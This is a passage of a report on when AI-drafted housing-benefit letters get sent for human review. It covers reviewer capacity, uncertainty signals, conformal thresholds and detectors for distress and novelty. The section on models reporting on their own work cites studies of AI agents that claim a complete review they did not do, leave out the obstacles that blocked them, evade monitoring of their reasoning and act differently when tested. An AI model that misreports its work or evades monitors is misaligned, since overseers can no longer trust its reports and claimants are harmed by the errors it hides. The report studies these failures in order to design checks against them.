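The formula treats each case separately, so it can select more cases than officers have time to read. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states that the number of outputs needing review, multiplied by the time each needs, must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If it does, some outputs go unreviewed or reviewers examine each one less thoroughly.

Suppose staff sickness leaves the council with 100 hours for its 1,500 referred letters. It has several options:

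- Officers can spend four minutes on each letter. If the catch rate falls to 40%, they correct 112 letters.
- They can keep to six minutes and read 1,000 letters in order of arrival. They again correct about 112, and 500 letters are waiting at the end of the year. A newly referred letter then waits six months.
- The system can release the 500 unread letters. Nobody waits, but about 93 of those letters contain errors.
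- The council can raise its threshold and refer only the 1,000 letters where review has the greatest expected benefit. If these hold 240 errors, officers correct 144.

Raising the threshold works best here, provided the council can rank its letters. This treats each review as costing more than £6, because an officer who reviews one letter has to leave another unreviewed. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes an equivalent approach, in which the designer sets a maximum rejection rate and then seeks the best performance within it.

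The first option is the hidden danger because an office can drift into it without deciding to. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion leaves patent examiners less time for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

A fixed threshold also ignores the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes in the cost of a referral the delay it causes for later cases, so its system refers fewer cases as the queue grows. This lowers the total cost, but the same draft might go to an officer on a quiet day and straight to the claimant on a busy one. When the queue is full, the system always sends the model's answer. Singapore's framework for AI agents instead recommends refusing the action by default if no supervisor is available. A council could let the threshold vary with the queue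 where errors would be minor, but not where the law requires review.

Reviewers also differ from one another. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, note that if one expert outperforms everyone else, a rule without workload limits will send that person every case. Their method sets a limit for each reviewer and allocates the whole batch at once. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. They also warn against Mozannar and Sontag's approach of training a model to concentrate on the cases it will keep, because the model will be weakest on the referred cases, which it would have to decide if staff were absent.

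Fatigue makes d depend on how much a reviewer has already read. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who improve during a short warm-up and then deteriorate. One example curve peaks at 95% accuracy and falls towards 50%. When the system accounted for fatigue, sharing image-classification tasks between people and AI gave better results than leaving them all to either. The curves draw on psychological research, but the simulation included no real reviewers, so a council could not use them to set its own limit.

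Hiring more officers helps, but Naito calculates that if the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a fixed capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. That argument applies to bodies such as patent offices, where anyone can submit more material. The number of tenants limits the number of housing-benefit claims, so a council has a better chance of keeping up, unless claimants start using AI to send much longer applications and appeals.

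### Who bears the harm of missed cases

With the trigger and 150 hours of review, 232 wrong letters still go out. The trigger missed 120 of these, and an officer read and approved the other 112. The council's records show the 168 corrections, but not the 232 errors unless someone complains. If officers became careless and their catch rate fell to 40%, the records would show only 112 corrections, and a manager might conclude that the model had improved.

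The council also learns least about the letters it trusts enough to send without review. In the system that Saketos and colleagues studied, there is no feedback on whether an accepted answer was wrong, so an early run of correct answers can lead the system to stop checking a type of case permanently. To prevent this, they use a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come back. For 10,000 letters, their formula would require about 450 reviewed letters at one confidence level, all correct, before it estimated that level's accuracy at 97.5%. That is nearly a third of the council's reviews for the year.

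Claimants bear most of the harm from missed cases. A tenant who is underpaid may fall behind on rent, and one who is overpaid may have to repay the excess later. The claimant with the monthly payslip loses £16 a week, while the council pays out less and saves the £6 a review would cost. If the council calculated h from its own accounts, it would ignore her loss and set its triggers to look for overpayments.

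## Tests of methods for detecting uncertain output

To use the referral formula, an office has to estimate p, the chance that an output is wrong, from signals that can come from the model itself, a second model or the case file. Researchers have mostly tested these signals on short factual questions, which are easier to mark than benefit letters. In those tests, signals from the model itself work fairly well when its mistakes vary between attempts, and much worse when it repeats the same mistake every time.

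### How software computes each signal

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The simplest signal of uncertainty combines the probabilities of the tokens in the output. Multiplying them penalises long texts. A 300-token letter in which every token had a probability of 99% would score about 5%. Taking the geometric mean avoids this but can hide a low probability on an important token. If the figure for weekly income had a probability of only 40%, the letter's geometric mean would fall from 99% to 98.7%. An office would learn more by looking only at the tokens in amounts, dates and names.

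Token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model may divide its probability between "we will pay you" and "your award is" even when the amount is in no doubt.

An office can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or use a method called P(True), which shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true and records the probability the model assigns to the token "True". A stated percentage is generated text like any other, so an office should compare it with actual results before trusting it.

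A third signal is agreement across repeated answers. Suppose the imaginary council's software asks the model ten times for a claimant's weekly income, with some randomness in each answer. Six answers say £300 in various wordings, three say £325 and one says £1,300. The software groups the answers by meaning, so "£300 a week" and "a weekly income of £300" count as the same. It then calculates the semantic entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i:

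−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90

Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give about 2.30. The council would refer the letter if the result exceeded a threshold. A letter makes many claims, so the software has to repeat the calculation for each one that matters.

A second model can answer the same question independently or judge the first model's answer. Some researchers instead use a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity as it processes an answer. The second model can have its own probe.

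Finally, software can split the letter into separate claims and compare each with the source file. Unlike the other signals, this comparison does not depend on a model's probabilities, unless the office uses a language model to make it.

### Measuring a detector

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. To measure it, an office groups letters by the system's stated confidence, and officers check how many in each group are correct. If the system assigned 95% confidence to each of 200 letters and 170 are correct, its accuracy is 85% and it is overconfident by ten percentage points.

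A well-calibrated system can still be useless for referral. Errors occur in 4% of the council's drafts, so a system that gave every letter 96% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but officers could not use it to choose which letters to read. A system might also rank letters well while getting all the percentages wrong. The ranking is enough for a council that reads the 1,500 most suspicious letters, but the referral formula requires accurate percentages because it compares likely small errors with unlikely large ones.

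The most useful measure for an office is the share of errors caught at a given referral rate. An error counts as caught if the trigger sends the letter to an officer, even if the officer then overlooks it. The council's trigger refers 15% of letters and catches 280 of the 400 errors, or 70%, while referring the same number of letters at random would catch 15%.

Researchers more often report AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a referral rate, but an office can use it to estimate roughly what share of errors a detector would catch at a given rate. If the scores of right and wrong letters follow bell curves of equal width, the council needs an AUROC of about 0.88 to catch 70% of errors while referring 15% of letters.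 With an AUROC of 0.63, it would catch only about 28% at the same referral rate.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared these signals on two kinds of error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They put science and trivia questions to four open models, all small and now well behind the leading systems. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two sets of questions.

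| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe of the model | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes of the model and a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

The probes in the table were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, which is closer to an office's situation than a test on questions like those used in training.

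Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy performed best when a model's errors varied across repeated answers and worst when the model repeated the same error. This is partly due to how semantic entropy is defined, since a repeated error has almost no entropy while some correct answers do vary. The other signals also became weaker on repeated errors, which the definition does not explain. The models gave many of these errors high probabilities and judged them to be true.

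The mix of errors therefore matters as much to the council as the method. Suppose half of its 400 errors are self-consistent and its trigger uses semantic entropy, with the scores that Tan and colleagues found for one model on science questions. On the same bell-curve assumption, the trigger would catch about 165 errors instead of 280. It would need to catch 267 to do better than officers reading every letter at the lower catch rate.

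Tan and colleagues found that, within two families of models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, an office that upgrades its model will have fewer errors, but checking whether repeated answers agree will miss a larger share of them.

A second model helped because different models tend to make different mistakes. A larger Llama model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that one Qwen model consistently got wrong. The second model's size mattered more than its maker. In one comparison, adding a probe of a small Llama model raised AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.85. Using a large Llama model instead raised it to 0.88, and using a large model from the same family as the original raised it to 0.87.

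An office could use this method even if its supplier gives no access to the drafting model's internal activity, because a probe of the large Llama model alone scored 0.87. The office would still need people to mark many outputs as right or wrong to train the probe. The 9.6% figure comes from general-knowledge questions and may not hold for casework. For example, two models that read the same payslip might both treat a month as four weeks, because that shortcut is common in their training text.

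Varying the format of a question reveals more about a model's uncertainty than repeating the question unchanged. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 older models on multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats, for example with the options in a different order. On a medical test, overall accuracy barely changed, but models changed their answers to more than half of the questions in at least one format. One model repeatedly chose tetracycline for a pregnant patient, despite its known risks in pregnancy, while a related model's answer changed with the order of the options.

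The council could apply this by changing the order of the documents in a file and comparing the drafts to find letters whose result depends on whether the payslip comes before the tenancy agreement. Ganesh and colleagues argue that an office should distrust such an answer even when it happens to be right. They also found, as Tan and colleagues did, that existing detectors mostly identify inconsistent answers rather than incorrect ones. Letting a model search for reference documents reduced errors overall but introduced new inconsistency, because a small change in wording could lead the search to different documents.

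### How often models guess

The easiest trigger to build refers a case to a human reviewer whenever the model outputs some form of "I don't know." Its value depends on how often the model gives this response when it cannot answer correctly.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in its announcement, also titled *AA-Omniscience* (2025), that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one at launch. In October 2026, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so later scores are not comparable with those from the launch.

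The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of questions a model answered wrongly divided by the number it did not answer correctly. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the share of failures that an "I don't know" trigger would catch. If a model's rate were 40%, for example, the trigger would catch 60 of every 100 failures.

A council that chose its model by general ability could still pick one poorly suited to this trigger. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on the firm's overall index in November 2026, but developers who tried the new models complained of more hallucinations, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

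A low hallucination rate is not enough either. According to Artificial Analysis, the most accurate model in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67% of the questions correctly. The lowest hallucination rate, 1%, came from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Even a model that knows little can achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it cannot answer, but a benefits office that used one would have to refer most of its letters to staff.

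The benchmark tests models' recall of training data, whereas a benefits model uses the claimant's file. The council should therefore run its own test, for example by removing the payslip from 100 files and counting how many drafts still state an income.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods use past cases to set a threshold for any suspicion score, with a mathematical guarantee. The standard version produces a set of possible answers. Suppose software assigns each claim to one of twelve categories. The office takes n past claims whose correct categories it knows and, for each, records one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. For a new claim, the set includes every category for which one minus the model's probability is no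 higher than the cut-off.

If the new claim comes from the same mix of cases as the old ones, the set contains the correct category with a probability of at least 1 − α, which is 90% when α is 10%. The office can then send a claim to a human reviewer if its set is empty or contains more than one category.

A guarantee of this kind would be almost useless for the council's letters. The drafts are already right 96% of the time, so the council could meet a 90% guarantee without reviewing any of them. A more useful guarantee would limit the share of faulty letters that the trigger misses.

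To set a threshold for referring letters, the council needs a sample of letters that officers have checked thoroughly. Suppose 99 of them are faulty. The council sorts these 99 by suspicion score, from lowest to highest, and uses the tenth score as the threshold, referring every new letter that scores at least that high. A new faulty letter is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among the old ones, and only the lowest ten would put it below the threshold, so the chance of missing it is at most 10%.

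This 10% is an average over all the samples the council might have drawn. With a sample of 99 faulty letters, the council's threshold could plausibly miss anywhere from about 5% to 16% of errors. The 10% is also an average over all kinds of claim, so if 5% of faulty letters concerned self-employed tenants, the trigger could miss every one of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of cases changes, for instance after a new regulation or a model update, so the council also needs a way to detect unfamiliar cases.

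The guarantee does not limit the number of referrals. If the suspicion score were no better than chance, the council would have to refer about 90% of all letters to catch 90% of the errors. Referrals would also be high if self-consistent errors made up a third of faulty letters and scored like correct ones. The council would then have to lower the threshold until it caught most of these errors, and would refer a large share of correct letters too.

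Collecting the sample would also take more review time than the council has in a year. At an error rate of 4%, officers would have to read about 2,500 letters to find 99 faulty ones. At six minutes each, that would take 250 hours, and the council has 150. Six minutes may also be too short, because officers find only 60% of errors at that pace. If they missed the payslip error in the sample, they would count those letters as correct, and the guarantee would not cover that kind of mistake.

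### When a model reports on its own work

An office may also ask an AI agent to say when it could not finish a task, and refer those cases for human review. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how reliable such reports are. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as turning a software team's list of outstanding work into a planning brief, and asked each agent to explain what its review had covered. Each model could process the text of all the files at once, and nothing prevented an agent from opening them.

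The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient test, counting a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model. Agents still left at least one file uncovered in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted that it had not covered everything | 152 | 20% |
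| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 28% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% |

A trigger that relied on the agent's own report would therefore have caught one incomplete review in five, while a trigger that compared the log with the list of files would have caught them all. Claude Opus 5 left a misleading impression in 59% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest rate among the models, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 96%. Agents told to delegate work to other agents covered more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

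The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Three of the five tasks concerned software, but an agent that summarises a benefit claim does similar work. It could state that it had considered all the documents without opening the hospital letter that explains why a tenant claimed late.

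Newer models do not necessarily report obstacles more reliably. Both GPT-6.2 models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". In two tests, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models more often left out something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. On most other alignment tests they performed about as well as their predecessor. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

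A council that referred every case in which the agent reported a missing document could thus lose referrals because its supplier updated the model. Its managers would see fewer reports of missing documents and might conclude that files had become more complete. Better instructions may help, but the council would have to test them again after each update. It would be safer for the software that opens the files to record each failure to open one and refer the case.

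Monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble is not a dependable substitute. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so good reporting in a trial before launch may not predict how it reports on real claims.

### Checking claims against the file

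Ganesh and colleagues conclude that measuring uncertainty cannot deal with persistent errors, which may instead require checking output against outside knowledge or using better training data. A benefits office can find much of that knowledge in the claimant's file and the regulations. How well checking against these sources works depends on the kind of claim being checked.

| Claim in the draft letter | Check | What it can miss |
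|---|---|---|
| "Your rent is £180 a week." | Compare the figure with the tenancy agreement | A later rent increase that is not in the file |
| "Your income is £325 a week." | Recalculate it from the payslip | A mistake in the formula that the software uses |
| "You must tell us about changes within a month." | Compare the sentence with the current regulation | An exception in a different regulation |
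| "You did not have a good reason for claiming late." | Check that the letter addresses each reason the claimant gave | A poor judgement about those reasons |

The first two checks need no language model if the documents are in a standard format. Ordinary software that recalculated the income would refer the claimant's letter for human review even if the model had produced £325 with high confidence every time. Such a check can catch self-consistent errors, but only in calculations that someone has anticipated. A council that could write this check could also have the software calculate the income and insert it into the letter, which would prevent the error and make the referral unnecessary.

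The log comparison in the study by Smyth and colleagues is a different kind of source check because it tests a claim about what the agent did. It would detect the unopened hospital letter but not the payslip error, because the model did open the payslip.

Most checks start from the draft letter, so they find false statements more easily than omissions. A draft can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the document that should have changed the result. To find such an omission, software has to start from the case file, list the facts that could affect the claim, and look for each one in the letter. Somebody must first decide which facts belong on the list, and an unusual file may contain one that nobody thought of.

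For claims about rules and reasons, the comparison usually requires a language model, which makes its own mistakes. False alarms add up because a letter contains many claims. If a letter makes 20 claims and the checker wrongly flags 1% of correct ones, it will refer about 18% of fully correct letters, which is more than the council's total referral rate. To keep that share below 4%, the checker could wrongly flag no more than one correct claim in 500.

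A council could limit these costs by using ordinary software to check amounts and dates, and a language model to check only the few sentences that decide the claim. No source would settle whether the claimant had a good reason for claiming late, so neither checker could show that the draft was right.

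## Tests of methods for detecting high stakes, affected rights and novel cases

To decide whether to refer a draft for human review, an office must know how likely the draft is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether the output affects someone's rights, and whether the case resembles earlier ones. Ordinary software can read many of these facts from a case record. When they appear only in free text, the office needs a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. In published tests, classifiers missed from under 10% to more than 40% of the cases they should have found.

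### Facts that software can read without a model

The imaginary council's case system already records the old and new award, who lives in the household and what the software is about to do. The council could refer letters with a rule like this:

```
limit = £100 if child_in_household or protected_person else £400

if claim_refused or new_award < old_award or amount_reclaimed > 0
   or one_off_payment > limit
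   or special_category_field_filled
   or action in {delete_record, change_bank_account}
   or any_required_field_blank:
       refer(letter)
else:
       send(letter)
```

An auditor can rerun this rule on old letters. A blank field triggers referral, because there may still be a child in the home.

The council has to consider its officers' time when it sets the conditions. If a third of claims involved a child and all of them were referred, officers would receive about 3,300 letters a year, but they have time for only 1,500. Involving a child or a protected person, such as an adult whose money someone else manages, therefore only lowers the limit for one-off payments. The claimant with the monthly payslip meets none of the conditions, so her letter still goes out.

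The rule also depends on what staff have recorded. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) studied nearly 3,000 incident logs from a UK police force, whose control-room staff can flag an incident for mental ill health. A language model found strong evidence of mental ill health in the text of 361 incidents, 220 of which staff had not flagged. The researchers checked by hand 57 passages that the model had labelled as strong evidence and agreed with every label.

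Police contacts told the researchers that staff apply the flags unevenly under pressure, and that a flag rarely changes the immediate response. Staff would probably apply a "vulnerable" box in a benefits system just as unevenly if ticking it didn't change anyone's work. Some flags may also record information missing from the text, since the model found no evidence in 121 of the 358 flagged incidents.

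### Complaints and distress in free text

A claimant might write, "Here is my new rent. I still don't see why you paid nothing for May." In the second sentence, the claimant may be using their legal right to ask for a decision to be reconsidered, but a busy office could log the whole message as a change of rent.

Beskorovainyi (2026), in *AI Appeals Processor*, tested a classifier on 1,500 Russian-language letters to a government agency. It labeled each letter a complaint, an application or a proposal, the three types in Russian law. It was correct for 78% of letters, compared with 67% for individual operators.

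The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to check about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit for a risk of harm. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software gives weights to particular words and phrases and flags a message if the resulting probability exceeds a threshold.

Two further tests come from financial services. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the bank NatWest that sorts fraud reports and hands customers to staff in situations such as when they show signs of vulnerability. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial service that detects scams, gambling harm and similar dangers in messages.

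| Detector | What it looks for | Share of real cases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beskorovainyi's classifier | Complaints | 78.1% | 19% of flags |
| DWP's message flag, 2024 | Risk of harm | 79.7% | 84.7% of flags |
| NatWest's agent | Situations that need a handoff | Over 90% | Under 10% of flags |
| Service tested in *SITO*, English texts | Scams and other harms | 88.6% | 1.3% of harmless texts |

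Urgent messages are rare, so even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. These matter less at DWP than their number suggests, because staff read every message and the flag only changes the order. If the council used such a flag to decide which messages a person read, one urgent message in five would go unread.

The true share could be higher still. DWP trained the model on flags from specialist staff, who had looked only at messages containing certain keywords. An urgent message without those words may therefore be labelled harmless in the training data. If DWP measured performance against the same kind of labels, it would not have counted such a message as missed.

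NatWest's high figures come from tests with fixed trigger phrases, which are easier to recognise than a customer's own words. The bank also compared an AI judge's ratings of whole conversations with experts' ratings. The two sets of ratings agreed in 79–92% of cases on objective qualities such as factual accuracy, but in only about 60% on empathy and frustration.

Many of the errors in Beskorovainyi's study arose because the legal definitions of complaint and application overlap. In a sample of misclassified letters, 42% had two purposes, such as reporting a broken lift and asking for its repair. An office could allow more than one label for each message. The software also removed common words, including Russian negations, before classifying a letter, so it could lose the difference between "I agree" and "I do not agree". Beskorovainyi, who led the product's development, did not test how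 much this affected the results.

DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes the department's second detector, software that reads about 25,000 letters a day and lists people who may need urgent help, for example because of domestic abuse or thoughts of suicide. Before launch, developers tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two redacted real letters. It made no mistakes in these tests.

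That is very little evidence for a system of this size. Even if the invented letters were as varied as real ones, a detector that misses 18% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of finding all 15. Staff reviewed the scanner's output daily after launch, but they could not find missed letters by reading a list of flagged ones. DWP has not published a miss rate.

Larger language models can also misread distress. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a model rated a post containing self-harm language as showing no distress, with high confidence, because it treated the post as a routine question about benefits. Models also discounted distress described in the past tense. A claimant who writes that she "couldn't cope" last month might therefore get an ordinary reply.

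Relins and Birks found that their model was much better at ruling out vulnerability than at confirming it. On their own reading, they agreed with more than 96% of its "no evidence" labels, but the model mislabelled hotel stays as homelessness and hospital visits as mental illness. Statistical correction lowered the estimated share of incidents with any evidence of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%.

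### Detecting unfamiliar cases

No one can list every kind of unusual case in advance, so novelty detectors measure how much a new case differs from past ones. Most first convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A nearest-neighbour detector then measures the distance from the new case to the closest past cases.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case lies from the average, allowing for how features vary together:

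D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new case, μ is the average of past cases and Σ is their covariance, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. A high rent and a low income may each be common, but if they rarely occur together, a case with both will have a large D.

Density methods estimate how probable a text is. One simple version uses perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the words of a text poorly. Drift detectors compare groups of cases. If 2% of the council's files exceeded the novelty threshold last spring and 6% do this month, officers have to find out what has changed.

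Distance and density measures work poorly on their own when an office wants to miss very little. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested three such methods at detecting toxic text. When set to catch 95% of it, they typically also flagged more than 80% of ordinary text, so an office using them would save its officers little reading. The paper's own method reduced false alarms to between 1% and 5%, but it may do less well on benefit claims, because an unusual claim probably differs less from a normal one than toxic language does from ordinary messages.

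Language models did better in a test of unfamiliar requests. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) used 5,500 English requests to a digital assistant, 1,000 of which fitted none of its 150 categories. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, recognised 85.6% of those 1,000 as unfamiliar. A smaller model trained on examples recognised 58.1%, and a method based on word counts recognised 36.4%.

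The published scores imply that Haiku also wrongly rejected more familiar requests, about 3.5% compared with about 0.2% for the trained model. If 100 of the council's 10,000 claims a year were unfamiliar, then at Haiku's rates the council would catch 86 of them but also refer about 350 ordinary claims, using more than a quarter of its review time.

Language models may not have this advantage everywhere. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), smaller trained models were best at finding unfamiliar requests. Every language model improved when given fewer known categories to choose from. A council could apply this result by asking the model only whether a claim fits the categories for its type of housing.

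### New law in ordinary words

The claim from the man on the canal boat is relatively easy to detect as novel, because words such as "mooring" are rare in housing-benefit files. But if the government changed how councils count a lodger's rent, a distance detector would miss the change, because files from before and after it would look the same. The closest past cases would also be the most misleading, because they all follow the old rule.

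Laws change often enough to matter. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared the law cited in Thai court decisions with the text in force in September 2026 and found that most decisions cited provisions that had since changed. In a set of test questions its researchers had based on 2024 statutes, 2.3% of citations were out of date two years later.

Models trained on old decisions can lose accuracy quickly. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained four small models on Ukrainian civil and commercial cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict case outcomes. On cases decided after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, their scores fell by 11 to 27 percentage points. Training general-purpose models on each period in order raised their wartime scores by 16.5 to 19 points, with no loss on older cases. These models performed worse than a simple word-count method even in their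 own period, but that method's score also fell, by about 28 points.

*CALRK-Bench* (2026) cites a 2025 test, LawShift, in which large language models often failed to adjust their judgments after a change in statute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that models also made the opposite error, applying a newer provision to events that an older one governed. They did so despite answering questions about the law itself well, and simple hints about timing improved their results considerably. A backdated housing-benefit claim could involve both errors if it covers weeks before and after a change in the law.

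A dated list of legal changes would be a better trigger than a novelty score. The council could refer every letter that relies on a changed provision until officers had checked enough of them. It could also refer every letter that covers a period both before and after the change. The software would need only the dates and a record of which provisions each letter uses. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) discusses giving the model the current statute as a remedy. This should prevent some errors, but past letters in the prompt could still contain the old rule.

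Software cannot use dates to detect that a claimant has made a new argument. It would have to find the argument, identify the legal issue and compare the argument with earlier ones. In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), one of the best models found only 62% of the passages containing legal arguments in Czech court decisions.

Identifying the issue was harder. *LexIssue* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, on classifying the disputed issues in Chinese civil cases. It scored 0.346 out of 1 at the first of three levels of detail and 0.185 at the third, and extra definitions and legal guidance lowered its scores. Newer models may do better, but claimants' letters are less orderly than court papers. A separate field for anything an official should consider, as on German tax returns, removes the need to detect the argument.

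### Language models as triage judges

An office can also give a language model a case and the costs of errors and reviews, then ask whether a person should review the case. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with errors that cost four times as much as a review. GPT-5-mini made the lower-cost choice in 65% of cases without instructions, in 76% when the prompt stated the costs, and in 87% when it also had more time to reason.

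Stating the costs made almost no difference for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B unless the model also reasoned at length. After the researchers trained it to calculate the expected cost step by step, it chose correctly almost every time. But the prompt included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction, a figure that a benefits office rarely has for an individual letter. Without that figure, the model used a made-up one and its score fell to about 84%.

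A judge that reads only an agent's account can also accept a false account. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs. In some, the agent reported success when the system's records showed otherwise. For the same amount of human review, specially trained detectors found four to eight times as many of these false reports as the best language-model judge.

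*SCOPE* (2026) turns a written policy into short yes-or-no questions for a model and combines the answers with ordinary code. In one example, the model answers whether a conversation warranted a human agent and whether the last reply provided one, and the code compares the two answers. A reply that only gives a phone number does not count as providing an agent. An office using this method could see which question the model got wrong, which is difficult when a single prompt covers the whole policy.

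### Escalation figures from two customer-service systems

Airbnb and the Chinese retailer Alibaba have published figures from live systems much larger than most government pilots. At Airbnb, a single model previously wrote the reply and decided whether to involve a person, so it could promise a transfer to a human agent without arranging it. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement in which handing the conversation to a person is a separate action, logged with a reason code.

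In a trial with about 2,700 users, the share of replies that offered contact with a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, and the share that connected a user to a person on request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%. The overall rate of handoffs to staff hardly changed, at 8.56% before the new system and 8.20% after. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the system was not keeping people from help.

A steady total is weak evidence on that point, because the system could be sending the same number of people to staff but not the ones who need it most. Airbnb cannot easily measure whether the right people reach staff when the danger is rare. Most of its safety-sensitive categories each make up well under 0.1% of conversation turns, so a sample of 10,000 turns would contain fewer than ten cases of each. The company instead uses separate safety detectors, which are set to accept more false alarms to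 reduce misses, and sends everything they flag to staff regardless of the main model's decision.

Alibaba's experiment shows that a trigger can correctly identify a case that needs human review, but do so too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 11,069 chats that an AI agent handled under human supervision in August 2024.

| What happened | Share of chats | Change in customer rating (out of 5) |
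|---|---|---|
| Software escalated a technical problem | 44.1% | None detected |
| Software escalated because the customer was upset | 8.6% | −0.93 |
| A worker stepped in first | 12.3% | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −0.86 |

The changes are relative to similar chats that people handled from the start. The software usually detected frustration late in a conversation. Upset customers were then 6 percentage points more likely to contact the company again about the same problem, even though a person had taken over. Workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so earlier. The study matched chats afterwards instead of assigning customers at random, so harder cases may explain some of the difference.

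The council could lower the threshold of a distress trigger so that it fires earlier, but this would cause more false alarms. It could also let claimants ask for a person at any point, which does not require the software to judge their mood.

### Unequal referral and deliberate wording

A detector may work less well for people who write in another language or dialect. DWP acknowledges that non-standard spelling could make its message flag inaccurate, and Beskorovainyi did not test whether error rates differed between groups. NatWest's agent blocks messages that are not in English. A public office should instead refer a message to a person when its software cannot handle the language, which software can usually identify reliably.

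*SITO* found that the service caught at least as large a share of harmful messages in Ukrainian, and in texts that mixed languages, as in English, although detectors are usually assumed to miss more in languages other than English. But among harmless texts that differed from harmful ones by only a few words, the service wrongly flagged 7 of 36 in original Ukrainian, compared with 3 of 111 in English. It flagged none of the 12 that the researchers had translated into Ukrainian. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an office should test with messages people actually wrote in each language.

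People may also choose their words to get a review or avoid one. A claimant who learns that certain phrases bring a quicker reply can add them, which takes up a few minutes of the council's time. Someone trying to divert another person's benefit will make the request sound routine. The rule for the council's letters guards against such wording because a change of bank account triggers a referral however the message describes it. The rule also compares the old and new awards, so an officer cannot avoid review by recording a reduction as a "change of circumstances".

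Secrecy offers some protection, but it also stops outsiders from checking whether referral is fair. Airbnb does not disclose the settings of its safety detectors. Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* reports that DWP withheld details of a fairness analysis of its model for Universal Credit advances because, DWP said, fraudsters could learn how the model works.

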